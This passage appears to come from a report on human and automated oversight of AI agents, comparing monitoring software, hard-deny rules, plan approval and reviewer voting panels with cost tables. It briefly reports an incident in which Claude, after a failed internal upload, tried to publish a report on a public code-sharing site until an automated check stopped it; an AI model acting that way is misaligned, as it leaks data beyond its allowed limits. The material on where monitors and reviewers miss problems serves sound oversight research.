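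Hossain and colleagues designed their monitoring software to label each action as allowed, a violation or unknown. Among 120 violations, it missed seven and labeled six unknown. Among 120 harmless actions, it raised five false alarms and labeled two unknown. If people reviewed only the unknowns, they would see eight of the 240 cases.

Hossain and colleagues also let the software block both violations and unknowns without asking anyone. Across two small AI models, successful attacks fell from 110 out of 240 to 13, while completed harmless tasks fell from 214 to 206. When the software could see only part of what the agent did, blocking every unknown cut harmless-task completion to 76.7%. They suggest sending the unknowns to a reviewer, along with a statement of what evidence is missing.

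Some actions may not need a vote. A fixed rule suits actions that are easy to recognise and almost never acceptable. For example, Anthropic's current check has a category of "hard denies", which it is meant never to approve. These include sending a user's code or secrets to an outside service. A user who wants such an action has to switch off the automatic mode or run the command personally.

### Voting on plans instead of steps

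Organisers can also ask reviewers to approve a plan once instead of each step. Nine reviewers who each spent 33 seconds on each of 50 steps would need just over four hours in total, compared with 45 minutes if each spent five minutes on the plan. They might also read the plan more carefully than single steps, as Claude Code's users seem to do.

Approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do. A reviewer could have reasonably approved the original plan, because the danger came from an improvised fallback.

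A better arrangement is for people to approve the plan and its limits, such as which files the agent may change and where it may send data. Software can then check each step against those limits and call people back when the agent exceeds them. In the invoice example, "send only the summary totals" is such a limit, but enforcing it requires the software to trace where the attachment came from.

### A worked design

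Suppose an AI submits 200 proposals a week, of which ten are bad. Reviewers see linked evidence, so each rejects 75.8% of bad proposals and 14.2% of good ones and spends 33 seconds on each vote. Suppose also that rejecting a good proposal wastes one hour of someone's work and that approving a bad one causes damage that takes 50 hours to repair. The last column adds these hours to the time spent reviewing.

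| Panel size | Objections needed | Bad proposals missed (of 10) | Good proposals refused (of 190) | Review hours | Total cost in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 | 27 | 1.8 | 150 |
| 3 | 2 (majority) | 1.5 | 10 | 5.5 | 90 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 70 | 5.5 | 83 |
| 5 | 3 (majority) | 1.0 | 4.3 | 9.2 | 61 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.1 | 29 | 9.2 | 45 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.01 | 102 | 9.2 | 111 |
| 9 | 5 (majority) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 16.5 | 39 |
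| 9 | 4 | 0.1 | 5.4 | 16.5 | 26 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.01 | 24 | 16.5 | 41 |

Of these designs, a panel of nine reviewers with a threshold of four objections uses the fewest hours. It misses about one bad proposal every 12 weeks, while a nine-person panel deciding by majority misses one about every two weeks. If a miss used up only ten hours, the four-objection rule and majority votes of five or nine reviewers would all use between 21 and 23 hours, so the choice would hardly matter.

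The organisers can save time without changing any decision by having reviewers vote one at a time and stopping once the result is certain. Under the four-objection rule, six approvals are enough to pass a proposal, since the three remaining reviewers can't block it. The average proposal then takes just under seven votes, and the weekly total falls from 16.5 hours to about 12.5.

Another way to save time is to have three people review each proposal first and send it to nine new reviewers only if someone objects. With the four-objection rule in the second round, this takes about 12 hours a week. It refuses two good proposals instead of five but misses 0.2 bad ones a week instead of 0.1, so its total cost is almost the same.

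All these figures assume that reviewers make independent errors and do as well as the volunteers in the experiment. The next table relaxes those assumptions for a panel of nine. Each cell gives the number of bad proposals missed, then the number of good ones refused.

| Reviewers | 5 objections | 4 objections | 2 objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked evidence, independent errors | 0.4 / 0.8 | 0.1 / 5.4 | under 0.01 / 71 |
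| Linked evidence, correlation of 0.1 | 1.1 / 6.4 | 0.5 / 15 | 0.04 / 66 |
| Short description (detection 45%, false alarms 8.3%) | 6.2 / 0.1 | 3.6 / 0.8 | 0.4 / 32 |
| Linked evidence, bad proposals rare (40%, 2%) | 7.3 / 0 | 4.8 / 0 | 0.7 / 2.5 |

The second row assumes that some proposals are harder to judge than others, so reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. The chance of an objection varies between proposals according to a beta distribution. A correlation of 0.1 reduces the effective panel size from nine to five. Under the four-objection rule, the panel then misses five times as many bad proposals and rejects almost three times as many good ones, and the total rises from 26 hours to 55. This is still the lowest total for a panel of nine, but it is now only slightly below the 62 hours for a panel of five with a two-objection rule.

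The third row uses the measured rates for reviewers who saw only a short description. The four-objection rule misses more than a third of bad proposals because most reviewers don't notice what is wrong. Requiring only two objections reduces the misses to 0.4 a week, but the panel then refuses 32 good proposals. Short descriptions take half as long to review, but the total comes to 59 hours, more than twice the total for the same panel with linked evidence and the four-objection rule. If reviewers detected problems as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, the four-objection rule would miss 9.8 of the ten bad proposals.

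The last row may be the most realistic, because bad proposals are much rarer here than in the experiment. It uses the earlier estimate of how much rarity raises reviewers' threshold for objecting. In that row, the four-objection rule misses almost half of the bad proposals. Requiring only two objections reduces the misses from 4.8 to 0.7, because needing fewer objections partly offsets the reviewers' higher threshold.

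Screening could address the same problem by increasing the share of bad proposals in the reviewers' queue. A filter as good as Anthropic's fast first stage, applied to all 200 proposals, would flag about nine of the ten bad ones and 16 of the good ones. If reviewers saw only the flagged proposals, 37% of them would be bad, and reviewers might perform more as they did in the experiment.

With bad proposals this common in the queue, the best rule for nine reviewers is to refuse a proposal if three of them object. The whole system would take about two hours of review a week, miss 0.7 bad proposals and refuse two good ones, for a total loss of 38 hours. Voting on every proposal would bring the total loss to 26 hours if reviewers stayed as alert as the volunteers were, but to at least 53 if the rarity of bad proposals made them less alert to the degree assumed in the last row.

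Nearly all the remaining misses would be proposals that the filter did not flag, and the filter's error rate is an estimate from only 52 coding cases. The organisers should therefore use some of the 14 hours they save to review a random sample of the unflagged proposals.
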